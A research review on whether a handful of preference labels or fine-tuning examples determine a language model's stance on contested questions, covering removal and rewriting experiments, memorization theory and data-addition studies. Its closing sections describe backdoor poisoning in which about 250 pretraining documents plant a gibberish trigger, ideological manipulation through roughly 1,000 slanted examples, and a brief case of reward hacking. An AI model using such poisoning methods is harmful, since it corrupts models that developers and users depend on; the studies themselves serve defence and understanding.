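These results are good evidence that preference labels caused the behavior, but 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the dataset and 127 times the 236 documents that take a side on migration in OLMo 2's DPO set. Leaving out four of the 20 models may have removed even more. If all 20 contributed equally and the researchers dropped every pair with a response from any of the four, they would have removed about 37% of the pairs. The probe did worse than the other two rankings for the smallest removals, which matters for anyone looking for a deciding set.

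The top-ranked pairs also had little to do with the topics of the test requests, so a search for words like "competitor" or "misinformation" would have missed most of them. The five that Xiao and Aranguri describe ask for crude or sexual stories, a comic trading card about a football player and a poem mocking a public figure. In each, the winning response complied and the losing one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the refusal won. The dataset therefore contained examples favoring both compliance and refusal, and the model's behavior depended on the balance between them.

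### The same test on four more models

In a later Goodfire paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) extended the result to other models and datasets. They worked mostly with Dolci, the preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs used to train Olmo 3. They ranked the pairs by how much more the losing response resembled a refusal than the winning one, and removed the top 5%, or about 13,000 pairs. For the largest model, Tulu 3 70B, they did the same with its own set of 337,000 pairs. The table gives the average rate of harmful responses.

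| Model | After SFT | After ordinary DPO | DPO without the top 5% | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

In three of the four models, removing the labels lowered the rate well below its level before DPO. If removal only undid what the model had learned from those labels, the rate would not have fallen below that level. The remaining pairs must have included many that rewarded refusal, and these had more effect once the opposing pairs were gone. Similarly, in the earlier example with a 33–27 split, removing labels from one side can leave the other side with the majority.

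The results table has no row for random removal, though deleting random pairs seems unlikely to make a model safer than it was before DPO. For the two smaller models, Bhalla and colleagues also tried removing 1% and 3% and reported the best setting, which was 5% each time. Since 5% was the largest amount they tried, the results don't show how few pairs would have been enough.

The last column shows what happened when they kept every pair but changed how much each one counted. This method, reward shaping, adds an offset to the margin $m$ in the DPO loss:

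$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\lambda(\tilde s_w-\tilde s_l)\big).$$

The standardized scores $\tilde s_w$ and $\tilde s_l$ measure how much the winning and losing responses resemble refusals, and $\lambda$ is negative. The offset therefore lowers the margin used in the loss when the winner is the refusal, so the pair keeps a large gradient, and raises it when the winner complies, so the pair gets a small gradient, as if the model had already learned it. With $\lambda=-5$, the setting for the two smaller models, a pair whose winner scores one unit higher than its loser starts with about 148 times the weight of a pair whose winner scores one unit lower.

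Reward shaping reduced harmful answers more than removal did, but also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On one test of harmless prompts, Olmo 3 7B's score fell from 0.98 to 0.80 after reward shaping and to 0.93 after removal. Reward shaping affects every pair that differs in refusal, so its success is further evidence that the signal was widespread.

### Removing a very narrow topic

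Harmful compliance is a broad behavior, but the same paper also looked for narrow ones, which are closer to a stance on a single question. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to group prompts by content and find how winning responses differed from losing ones within each group. They used these differences to predict how DPO would change the model. The predictions were accurate for changes across the whole dataset ($R^2=0.9$, where 1 is perfect) but less so for changes tied to one kind of prompt ($R^2=0.58$), partly because such groups often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

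One group of examples involved fan fiction in which characters bathe in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The winning responses contained the scene, and the losing ones were refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories more enthusiastically. According to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the research, the method can find this behavior, and the examples responsible for it, before training.

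The retraining test supports only part of that account. Removing the whole group, 0.3% of the pairs, left the behavior as strong as before. The table shows this and three other attempts at removal, all with Llama 3.1 8B and 100 test prompts per behavior.

| Behavior and measure | After SFT | After ordinary DPO | After removal and DPO | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction, average rating of seven features | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 0.3% |
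| Fan fiction, with a keyword filter instead | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 0.10% |
| Naming the benchmark that a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 28% | Not given |
| Invented web links on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 | 3.75% |

The keyword filter is the closest match in size to removing every label on a contested topic. It removed about 260 pairs, close to the 236 documents that take a side on migration in OLMo 2's DPO data. The fan-fiction pairs were also unusually one-sided, which should have made their removal more noticeable. The paper's explanation is that Olmo 3's SFT data contains a much larger group of such stories, so the model already had the behavior, and other fiction pairs in the DPO data could have strengthened it.

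Ai2 (2026), the institute that built Dolci, says of the broader safety result that the researchers traced "part of" the increase in harmful answers to individual examples. Even that would be too strong for the fan fiction, because the 0.3% wasn't necessary for the behavior, though it is an obvious place to look for the cause.

### When a ranking does no better than chance

Removal has an even poorer record with SFT data. Luo and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which deleting or upweighting examples chosen with influence functions worked little better than doing the same with random examples. One study included a behavior close to a stance, presenting both sides of an issue.

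The researchers trained a small LoRA version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 SFT examples. They studied several behaviors that became more common during training, including presenting both sides, telling users that their feelings are valid, using bold type and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples using EK-FAC, two activation-based methods, and a language model judge. Removing the top 10% or even 25% generally reduced a behavior no more than removing random examples did, with refusal the main exception. When they removed more and more examples in the judge's order, the model's tendency to present both sides declined at the same pace as under random removal.

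Further runs made it seem even less likely that a small set of examples was responsible. A model trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, still picked up most of the behaviors. Deleting the bold markup from every training example didn't reduce the share of answers that used bold.

Some of the ranking methods worked in a positive control. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to make models misbehave more widely, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 random examples lowered the rate to 13.9%. Removing the examples EK-FAC chose lowered it to 12.2%, compared with 2.7% for a probe's choices and zero for the judge's. The judge had found 97% of the bad examples. EK-FAC had found 71%, but removing its choices worked only slightly better than removing examples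 at random.

One explanation is that SFT didn't teach most of these habits. The last part of Olmo 3's pretraining already included instructions and worked solutions, so almost any SFT data might have prompted it to act like an assistant, habits included. When the researchers gave the model from before SFT the beginning of an answer and let it continue, it showed most of the habits. Only refusal and validating feelings seemed to be new. But removal didn't work well for validating feelings either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

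The experiment's small model was a poor substitute for the published Olmo 3. It showed the chosen behaviors to some degree in 49% of its answers, compared with 98% for Olmo 3. The result on bold type is also uncertain. Someone else's quick attempt to reproduce it found bold type in 69% of the earlier model's answers, compared with 29% originally, and removing bold from the right examples did help. That attempt may have used different questions. The finding about presenting both sides doesn't depend on the result on bold type.

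### Rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues compared deleting training examples, which removes their effect, with rewriting them, which changes it. They trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 SFT examples and studied abstention, where the model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 1,600 examples (2.5%) that seemed to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 that seemed to discourage it most. For each set, they ran four versions of training: they deleted the examples, doubled their weight, replaced the responses with refusals, or replaced the responses with statements of willingness to help. They kept the data in the same order throughout.

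Deletion and doubling had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way. Selecting 800 or 3,200 examples or using other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting worked in both directions, and its effect grew with the number of examples. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Unmodified | Random examples rewritten as refusals | "Encouraging" examples rewritten | "Discouraging" examples rewritten |
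|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Choosing which examples to rewrite by influence added 2 to 16 percentage points over choosing them at random. It also beat several other rankings, including one based on activations, so the best ranking method depends on the behavior and on what researchers do with the examples.

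In a second experiment, on safety, rewriting random examples had about half the effect of rewriting examples chosen by ranking. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had a safety score of 0.841 on one benchmark of harmful requests. Deleting the examples that seemed to encourage refusal lowered the score only to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Replacing the responses in the examples that seemed to encourage refusal with statements of willingness to help lowered it to 0.416, but doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.631. Changing a stance by rewriting 2.5% of the examples therefore doesn't show that the stance came from those examples.

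The same limit applies to what Luo and colleagues call intervention leverage. Their replacement responses were short templates unrelated to the prompt's content, such as a statement of readiness to comply. Such templates can teach a model to refuse or comply, but teaching it a stance on immigration would require replacements that argue for a position. The researchers consider their method most natural for behaviors with clear opposites, such as abstaining and answering.

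The rewriting mainly targeted questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises, and abstention rose most on those. The effect was much smaller on subjective questions, the category closest to contested ones. Targeted changes to one kind of refusal may therefore leave a model's willingness to take positions mostly unchanged.

If ranking examples for a large model is too expensive, a small model's ranking may work instead. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models shared 41.5% of their most encouraging examples and 49.5% of their most discouraging ones, which is more overlap than Zhang and colleagues' work on preference pairs would suggest. Rewriting examples chosen using the small model generally worked better than rewriting random ones in the other three models too. These results concern SFT and rewriting, though, and deletion might not transfer as well.

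### What a hundredth of the data can predict

Predictions of value changes made without retraining give some evidence that the signal is spread across the dataset. Researchers measured how strongly Olmo 3 favored 265 values, such as intellectual property rights and sexual freedom, at each stage of training. The largest shifts came during SFT on ordinary instructions and during DPO. To predict the DPO shifts, they averaged the difference in activations between winning and losing responses over the dataset, then compared that average with a direction for each value. The predicted order of the changes correlated with the actual order, and 1% of the dataset gave similar predictions.

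If the signal had come from a few hundred pairs, a 1% sample would have contained only a few of them, and the prediction should have varied a lot from sample to sample. The result therefore suggests that the model learned these values from many pairs spread throughout the data. But many of the 265 values rise and fall with the model's tendency to refuse, so the method may mostly be predicting one broad trait. A 1% sample is also too small to show much about a single topic. If migration has the same share in Dolci as in OLMo 2's data, the sample would contain about two pairs that take a side on it. Nobody trained a model on the 1% alone, so the result doesn't show that 1% of the labels would have been enough to cause the changes.

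The same researchers ran DPO on 16,000 pairs from Olmo 3's data, and again with the labels flipped. Training on the flipped labels changed the model's values more, mostly toward refusal. Apparently the caution that SFT had taught was easier to strengthen than to weaken. The effect of flipping a label therefore depends on the model's starting point as well as on the label.

In another run, training Olmo 3 on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs made it less safe, even though the labels generally favor the safer of two responses. This is probably because even the preferred responses were less safe than what the model would have written itself. Similarly, if a model already strongly supports immigration, training it on a pair in which a mildly supportive answer is preferred to an opposing one might reduce its support.

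### Why the results differ

The experiments look contradictory mainly because they changed different amounts of data, at different stages, in different ways.

| Stage and behavior | Change | Share of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, harmful requests with a formatting instruction | Remove | 8% | 63% fewer harmful answers |
| The same | Flip | 8% | 78% fewer |
| DPO, harmful requests in four models | Remove | 5% | 28% to 75% fewer |
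| DPO, fan fiction | Remove | 0.1% to 0.3% | Almost no change |
| SFT, presenting both sides | Remove | 10% to 25% | No better than random |
| SFT, abstention | Remove | 2.5% | Weak and inconsistent |
| The same | Rewrite | 2.5% | 7 to 21 points more abstention |

Most of the successes with removal involve refusal. Refusal is easy to recognize, and a pair in which one response refuses and the other complies has a very wide gap, so the right examples are easier to find by ranking. The amount of data removed also matters. Removing 2.5% of the SFT data did not consistently affect refusal in Luo and colleagues' experiments, but larger removals from other datasets did.

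Redundancy probably explains most of the failures. If the model learned a behavior in pretraining or SFT, or learns it indirectly from thousands of other examples, deleting the obvious examples changes little. In the extreme case, removing every preference label leaves the SFT model as it was. Flipping and rewriting don't have this limit because they add new evidence for the other side.

A stance combines both kinds of behavior. Its neutral share includes refusals, so removing general labels that reward or punish refusal could change how often a model takes any position on immigration. The side it takes may be more like the fan fiction case, where few labels were on the topic and the SFT data had already taught the same thing. If so, removing a model's immigration labels would usually change its stance on immigration less than removing a much larger number of labels that never mention the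 subject. This is an inference from other behaviors, and no experiment here tests it.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies removes the human preference labels on one contested topic, retrains the model and measures its stance. The experiment could be done with existing resources, since open models come with their SFT versions and preference data, and V-PRISM can measure the result.

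A topic can be common in the training data without having much effect on the model, so the first step is to check whether preference training moved the stance at all. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports political content in 1.74% to 3.74% of examples, based on samples of 3,000 from OLMo's SFT and DPO data. Among the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model, it found none related to politics. It found three related to Midjourney, an image generator that appeared in only about 0.1% of the examples.

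Climate action might be a better first topic than immigration, since support for it rose by 0.27 when Bhatia and colleagues trained a model on UltraFeedback with SimPO. But GPT-4 made UltraFeedback's labels, so a test of human judgments would need a dataset such as HH-RLHF, and a topic on which training with that dataset had shifted the model's stance.

Suppose such a dataset has 60,000 labels, 60 of them on the chosen topic. The usual random control would be too weak, because a random 60 would contain an on-topic label only about once in 17 tries. A stricter control removes 60 labels on another contested topic, with similar lengths and value gaps. Replacing whatever goes with unrelated pairs keeps the amount of training constant. The main versions of the experiment would be these:

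| Preference labels | SFT examples | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| All kept | All kept | The baseline |
| 60 on another topic removed | All kept | Whether removing any similar labels has the same effect |
| 60 on the topic removed | All kept | Whether the labels are necessary |
| 60 on the topic flipped | All kept | Whether they are a good place to intervene |
| All kept | Those on the topic removed | Whether the SFT examples are necessary |
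| 60 on the topic removed | Those on the topic removed | Whether the two stages back each other up |
| 3,000 that most affect refusal or hedging removed | All kept | Whether a general trait matters more |

The sixth row matters because the two groups of labels may be redundant. If removing either group alone changes nothing but removing both changes the stance, then each group was enough to maintain it, and someone who studied only the preference labels would wrongly conclude that they had no effect. The last row needs its own control, with 3,000 random labels removed.

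The number of training runs depends on how much the stance varies between seeds. If the standard deviation is $\tau$ and the smallest change worth detecting is $\delta$, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level takes about

$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\tau}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each version. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a 5-point change takes about 6 runs per version and a 2-point change about 35. The eight versions, including the extra control, would need 48 runs for the larger effect and 280 for the smaller one. For a model with 1 billion parameters, 48 runs are well within reach of a university group.

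A full result would also include the smallest number of labels whose removal changes the stance. Researchers could rank the 60 labels by influence and remove the top 5, 10, 20 and then 40, with the same numbers of random on-topic labels removed as a control. If removing the top 10 moved the stance as much as removing all 60, then at most 10 labels would be enough to decide it. If removing all 60 made no difference, removing labels on the topic could still matter in a model that had learned less about it beforehand, so the experiment would be worth repeating on a second topic and a second base model before drawing a general conclusion.

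## Memorization and questions that appear rarely in the data

Sixty labels is a lot for one contested question, and a dataset with that many on immigration may have only one on whether the law should let people sell a kidney. In the earlier example, reversing the 33–27 majority took seven removals, but a single label reflects only one annotator's choice. If a few preference labels decide a model's stance on any question, it is most likely to be one like this. The model would have to learn something lasting from that one example, which researchers study as memorization.

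### Why a good learner memorizes

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorization as a difference between two probabilities. Let $\mathcal{A}(S)$ be the model that training produces from dataset $S$, and say that a model fits example $i$ if it predicts that example's label. Then

$$\text{mem}(i)=P\big(\mathcal{A}(S)\text{ fits }i\big)-P\big(\mathcal{A}(S\setminus\{i\})\text{ fits }i\big).$$

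The memorization score for example $i$ is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the probability for a model trained on the same data without $i$. Both probabilities reflect the randomness in training. If models classify a photo correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 90% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.05, because the models learned nearly everything they needed from other photos. If they classify it correctly only 10% of the time without training on it, the score is 0.85 and the models trained on it have memorized the label.

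The score for a preference label is how much training on that label raises the probability the model gives to the winning response. In the 33–27 example, that probability is 55% with all the labels and 54.2% without one of the 33, so the score is below 0.01. If the topic had only one label, the probability might be 50% without it and close to 100% after enough training on it, so the score would be nearly 0.5.

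Feldman argued that even the best possible learner often has to memorize. Suppose the data consist of many subgroups, such as bird species photographed from particular angles, with a few of them common and a great many rare. In a dataset of $n$ examples, some subgroups will appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that they will probably never appear again, but others make up about one in $n$ of all cases and will come up again. A single example doesn't show which kind it belongs to, so a learner can get the second kind right only by memorizing both.

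Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so. Each example that appears once and that the learner gets wrong adds at least $\tau_1$ to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner:

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subgroup, and the ratio is the average frequency of the subgroups that appeared exactly once. Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, where the $i$-th most common subgroup has frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten classes, the best learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit those single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

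### Evidence from photos and news articles

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on image classifiers. Retraining once per photo was impractical, so they trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. To give each photo a memorization score, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, about 32% of the training examples scored at least 0.3. Removing those examples lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

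They also found 1,462 test photos, 2.9% of the total, on which accuracy depended strongly on at least one memorized training photo. For 1,298 of these, it depended on just one. On a smaller dataset, CIFAR-100, removing all such influential training photos lowered accuracy from 72% to 45% on the test photos they influenced. That drop accounted for nearly all of the overall loss in accuracy, so the memorized photos had helped almost exclusively with test photos that resembled them.

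Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the definition to text:

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(\mathcal{A}(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(\mathcal{A}(S),x)\big].$$

The score for a document $x$ is the average of $M$ over models trained on random subsets $S$ of the data that include $x$, minus the average over models trained on subsets that don't, where $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. The scores come from 400 small language models trained on each of three datasets. Among news articles with near-duplicates, those with more copies had lower scores (a correlation of −0.39), because removing one copy makes little difference when others remain. A low score may therefore mean only that the model could learn the same thing from other texts, not that it learned little from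 this one.

Replacing the second $x$ in each term with another document $x'$ gives the *counterfactual influence* of $x$ on $x'$. For most articles outside the training set, no single training article had much influence. The strongest effects were between almost identical texts, such as two websites' copies of one report. That would be evidence against the idea that one label decides a stance, since users rarely ask a question in the annotator's exact words. But these models had only 112 million parameters, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues suspected that more capable ones would show influence between texts that share a meaning but no wording.

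### What reward models memorize

The closest study of preference labels is Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on PRISM and 25 times on Community Alignment, leaving out about a fifth of the users each time. For each winning response, they then compared the probability given by models trained with the labels of the user who chose it to the probability given by models trained without them.

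Most pairs didn't need memorizing, because the models usually ranked them correctly whether or not they had trained on them. In PRISM, the pairs that did need it tended to break a simple rule, for example because a very short response had won. The models also got better at pairs in which the user strongly preferred one response, but only if they had trained on those pairs. In PRISM, this is partly due to the researchers' loss, which took the strength of each preference into account. The loss for Community Alignment didn't, and the pattern was similar.

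PRISM pairs with one-sided responses on politically charged topics had middling probabilities both with and without training. Even after three passes through the data, the models hadn't fully adopted the annotators' verdicts on these questions. Verhoeven and colleagues think this is because users with different views prefer different responses, so the labels conflict.

This counts somewhat against the idea that a few memorized labels decide stances. But controversial topics are common in PRISM, so a label about abortion there can be contradicted by many others, unlike a lone label about kidney sales. The scores also reflect removing whole users, who contributed about 41 pairs each on average, rather than single labels.

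### What the finished model can repeat

What a reward model memorizes matters only if it reaches the language model. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, followed training examples through each stage of training. They had a Gemini model write 6,554 Python programs and put made-up file paths, some containing people's names, into 1,489 of them. They then gave trained models the start of each program, and counted an example as memorized if the model's continuation was within 10% of the original, measured in character edits, and the continuation from a control model trained without the data was not.

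| How the model trained on the examples | Ordinary code memorized | Made-up file paths repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning, Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning, Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

IPO (identity preference optimization), like the closely related DPO, trains directly on preference data. The comparison is imperfect because the IPO runs used different base models, and IPO hardly raised the figure for file paths. Still, the gap on ordinary code is large, as one would expect when a reward model provides only scores and no text.

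In a separate run, the model memorized 319 ordinary examples during SFT. Between 43% and 47% of them stayed memorized after reinforcement learning on other data, although according to the paper's abstract, most did. Whether file paths stayed memorized depended on the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The model repeated 54.8% of the paths before reinforcement learning, the same share afterward with a strong penalty, and 12.6% with a weak one.

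Another way to test for memorization is to guess from the finished model whether a given pair was in its training data. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) did this by comparing how much training had changed the probabilities of the pair's two responses. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and questions from Stack Exchange, the AUC was 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO, where 0.5 is chance. For movie reviews, where the more positive text was always preferred, the AUC was only 0.56 after DPO. The model had learned that rule within the first fifth of a pass through the data, so individual pairs had little detectable effect.

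At realistic scale, even DPO data is hard to detect. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with SFT, DPO on 260,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning. Across 13 detection methods and four kinds of task, the AUC for the DPO data was between 0.43 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Methods that compare the model with a reference model can do better, but *WildTrace* found them inadequate too. None of the four tasks concerned contested questions.

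### Repeating the words and adopting the verdict

A model can learn a position from a preference pair without being able to repeat either response, so a failure to reproduce the responses doesn't show that the label had no effect on the model's stance. Suppose the winning response has 200 tokens and the SFT model gives each token a probability of one half, so the probability of generating the whole response is about $6\times10^{-61}$. If DPO raises the response's log-probability by 20, which is enough for a margin of 2 at $\beta=0.1$, the response becomes 485 million times as likely, but its probability is still only about $3\times10^{-52}$. Yet the model now clearly favors it over the losing response, and may favor other answers with the same position.

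In one failed run by Pappu and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a weak penalty produced a model that answered every prompt with "#", the character that starts a comment in Python. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned to score comments highly, since 40–50% of the lines in its training examples were comments and all the examples counted as good. If so, the labels determined the model's behavior even though it wasn't repeating the examples.

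The 0% result for file paths is also weaker evidence than it looks. The reward model had learned to score the made-up paths highly, but reinforcement learning can only reward what the language model writes, and the language model would almost never write one of those paths by chance. It often writes supportive answers about immigration, so a reward model's scores for those answers can influence its training much more easily.

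Tests that match characters can also miss recalled text. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with only the markers that open a user's turn and compared its output with its SFT data. They found at least ten times as much memorized material when they matched by meaning instead of by characters. One output repeated a training problem with different answer options, which character matching would have scored as new. Matching by meaning still measures only whether the model reproduces a text, not whether it has adopted the text's position.

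### A paraphrase test

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues proposed measuring a text's influence on its own paraphrases, to separate content from wording. The same idea works for a preference label. A label might favor an answer that supports paying kidney donors over one that opposes it. Researchers would train one group of models with the label, one without it and one with it flipped. The models trained on the original and flipped labels see the same words, so a difference between those two groups comes from which answer the label favors. Researchers would then measure how far the effect reaches.

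| Test questions | Example | What an effect here suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The original pair | The same prompt and responses | The model learned at least this comparison |
| Paraphrases | The same question and positions in new words | It learned the verdict on this question |
| Neighboring questions | Paying blood donors or surrogate mothers | It learned a position on a wider topic |
| Held-out topics, with no labels in training | The death penalty | It learned a general habit, such as committing to a side |

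If one label affected only the model's response to the original pair, that would be memorization in the narrow sense, and few users would notice it. If the label affected responses to paraphrases but not to neighboring questions, that would be the clearest sign that it had decided the model's stance.

Paraphrasing has to vary style as well as vocabulary. If the supportive answer was also the longer one, a model that had only learned to prefer long answers would pass, so the supportive answer should be the shorter one in half of the paraphrased pairs. Researchers should also measure the stance of answers the models write themselves, since a model can rank two given responses as the annotator did and still write neutral answers.

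One set of runs can test many labels, which keeps the number of runs manageable. If each run includes a random half of 60 labels, every label is present in about half of the runs. With the earlier assumptions (a standard deviation of 3 points between runs and a 2-point effect), comparing runs with and without each label would take about 70 runs in total, or somewhat more because the changing mix of other labels adds noise. At the usual 5% threshold, about three labels would seem to matter by chance alone, so any that stand out need a second round of runs. No published study appears to have done this for a contested question.

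### Where the long-tail argument fails

Feldman's argument assumes that the learner can't predict the answer for a rare subgroup without an example from it. A language model usually can. Its preference data may include only one label about kidney sales, but its pretraining data includes many arguments about them.

Labels on contested questions are also noisy. To account for noise, Feldman takes the error added by ignoring a lone example and multiplies it by a margin, which is how much more likely the example's label is to be right than any other label. If annotators split 55–45, that margin is 0.1, so memorizing one annotator's choice reduces expected error a tenth as much as memorizing a reliable label. This calculation treats the majority's choice as right, which is a strong assumption when people disagree about values.

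The two problems add up. Suppose earlier training suggests an 80% chance that most annotators prefer the neutral answer, and then one annotator from a population split 55–45 picks the supportive one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the majority prefers the supportive answer rises only from 20% to 23%, so a learner trying to match the majority should barely adjust.

The argument explains when memorizing is useful, but networks also memorize useless labels, including mistakes. In practice, the amount of repetition often limits how much they memorize. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues made 60 passes through their data and saw memorization grow throughout, while developers usually make one or a few passes over a preference dataset. The reward models in Verhoeven and colleagues' study predicted new preferences best after a single pass, so a developer would have good reason to stop there.

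The size of the dataset and the label's position in it probably also matter. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts into pretraining data at controlled rates. Models memorized a text less well when there was more other data, and could forget it if it didn't appear again later in training. If preference training works the same way, one label about kidney sales would matter more among 5,000 pairs than among 378,000, and more near the end of training than at the start.

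The argument is most convincing for questions that are rare in every stage of training, such as a local dispute that began after developers collected the pretraining data. The model would have little other data relevant to such a question, so a single label might largely determine its stance.

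## How few added labels can shift a stance

One label about kidney sales can decide a model's stance only if very little data can shift stances. Researchers test this by adding examples rather than removing them, which shows whether a small set is enough to change a stance. Most of these studies add SFT examples, and those that add preference labels usually get them from models or simulated users.

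### Examples about the question itself

Bhatia and colleagues pushed some stances most of the way to one side using DPO on about 860 synthetic pairs per topic. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) did something similar with SFT in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning response to each of about 6,000 instructions on six topics, including immigration, race and guns. They trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 responses from one side of one topic. GPT-4 classified the trained models' answers as left-leaning (−1), neutral (0) or right-leaning (1), and each model's score was its average.

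Both models generally moved toward the side they had trained on. Some of GPT-3.5's scores rose by almost 2, meaning its answers went from nearly all left-leaning to nearly all right-leaning. These scores may exaggerate what an ordinary user would notice, because the test prompt allowed neutral answers but probably discouraged them by asking for an answer with "a distinct political ideology".

### Feedback from two political audiences

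Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) used preference labels, though from simulated users, in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They started with the 500 survey questions in their training set on which US Democrats and Republicans differed most. The model wrote eight answers to each question, each of which had to pick one of the survey's options. A simulated user then preferred an answer whose option was most popular with that user's party and rejected one whose option was least popular.

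One copy of each model received labels from an audience that was 90% Democrats, and a second copy from an audience that was 90% Republicans. Each question had 50 simulated users, so 500 questions could give each copy up to 25,000 pairs to train on.

The researchers tested both copies on 160 other questions with large partisan gaps. Over five runs per model, the copies disagreed on an average of 40.9% of the questions for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral 7B. In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience chose answers that were more popular with Democrats, relative to Republicans, than the other copy's.

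The political shift was smaller than those percentages suggest. The researchers scored each answer by subtracting its support among Republicans from its support among Democrats. The figures they used to calibrate a later simulation imply that the two copies differed by only about 2 to 4.5 points on this measure. Many of the changed answers probably made little political difference or moved in the opposite direction from the one intended.

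Some of the changes could also be noise, since the main experiment didn't compare two copies trained on feedback from the same kind of audience. The closest comparison is from a smaller Qwen model. Its two copies disagreed on 3.8% of questions when both had feedback from the general population, compared with 31.9% when each had its own audience. This suggests most of the divergence was real.

The same small model diverged more often with more feedback, on 20.6% of questions with 10 users per training question, 26.9% with 20, and 32.9% with 50. But each figure comes from a single run. Another run with the same settings as the 26.9% run but a different random seed gave 31.9%, so a difference of 5 or 6 points between runs could easily be chance.

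Training settings mattered more than the number of labels. With one pass through the data instead of two, and a third of the learning rate, the same number of simulated users separated the two Qwen copies on only 3.1% of questions and the two Mistral copies on 3.8%. The number of labels needed to move a stance therefore depends on how strongly the developer trains on them.

Real users might supply one-sided feedback without anyone planning it. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. In a simulation, they found that models could attract politically different users, learn from them and drift further apart. Pooling feedback across the models largely prevented this. The simulation's 90–10 audiences were a deliberate stress test, and the study doesn't show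 that any deployed models have drifted apart this way.

### Why a count and a percentage tell different stories

All the labels in that experiment were political. In an ordinary dataset, a few slanted labels would be mixed with many others, and researchers disagree about how much the others matter. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models on corrupted preference data and found a log-linear relationship between the corrupted share and the effect. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, going from 1% to 2% increases the effect as much as going from 4% to 8%. Larger models weren't always harder to influence.

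Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the share of poisoned documents in the training data hardly mattered (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

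Whether the number of added examples or their share of the data matters probably depends on what else the data contains. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them gives the model little reason to change how it responds to that phrase. By contrast, every other example that bears on immigration can also influence the model's stance on it.

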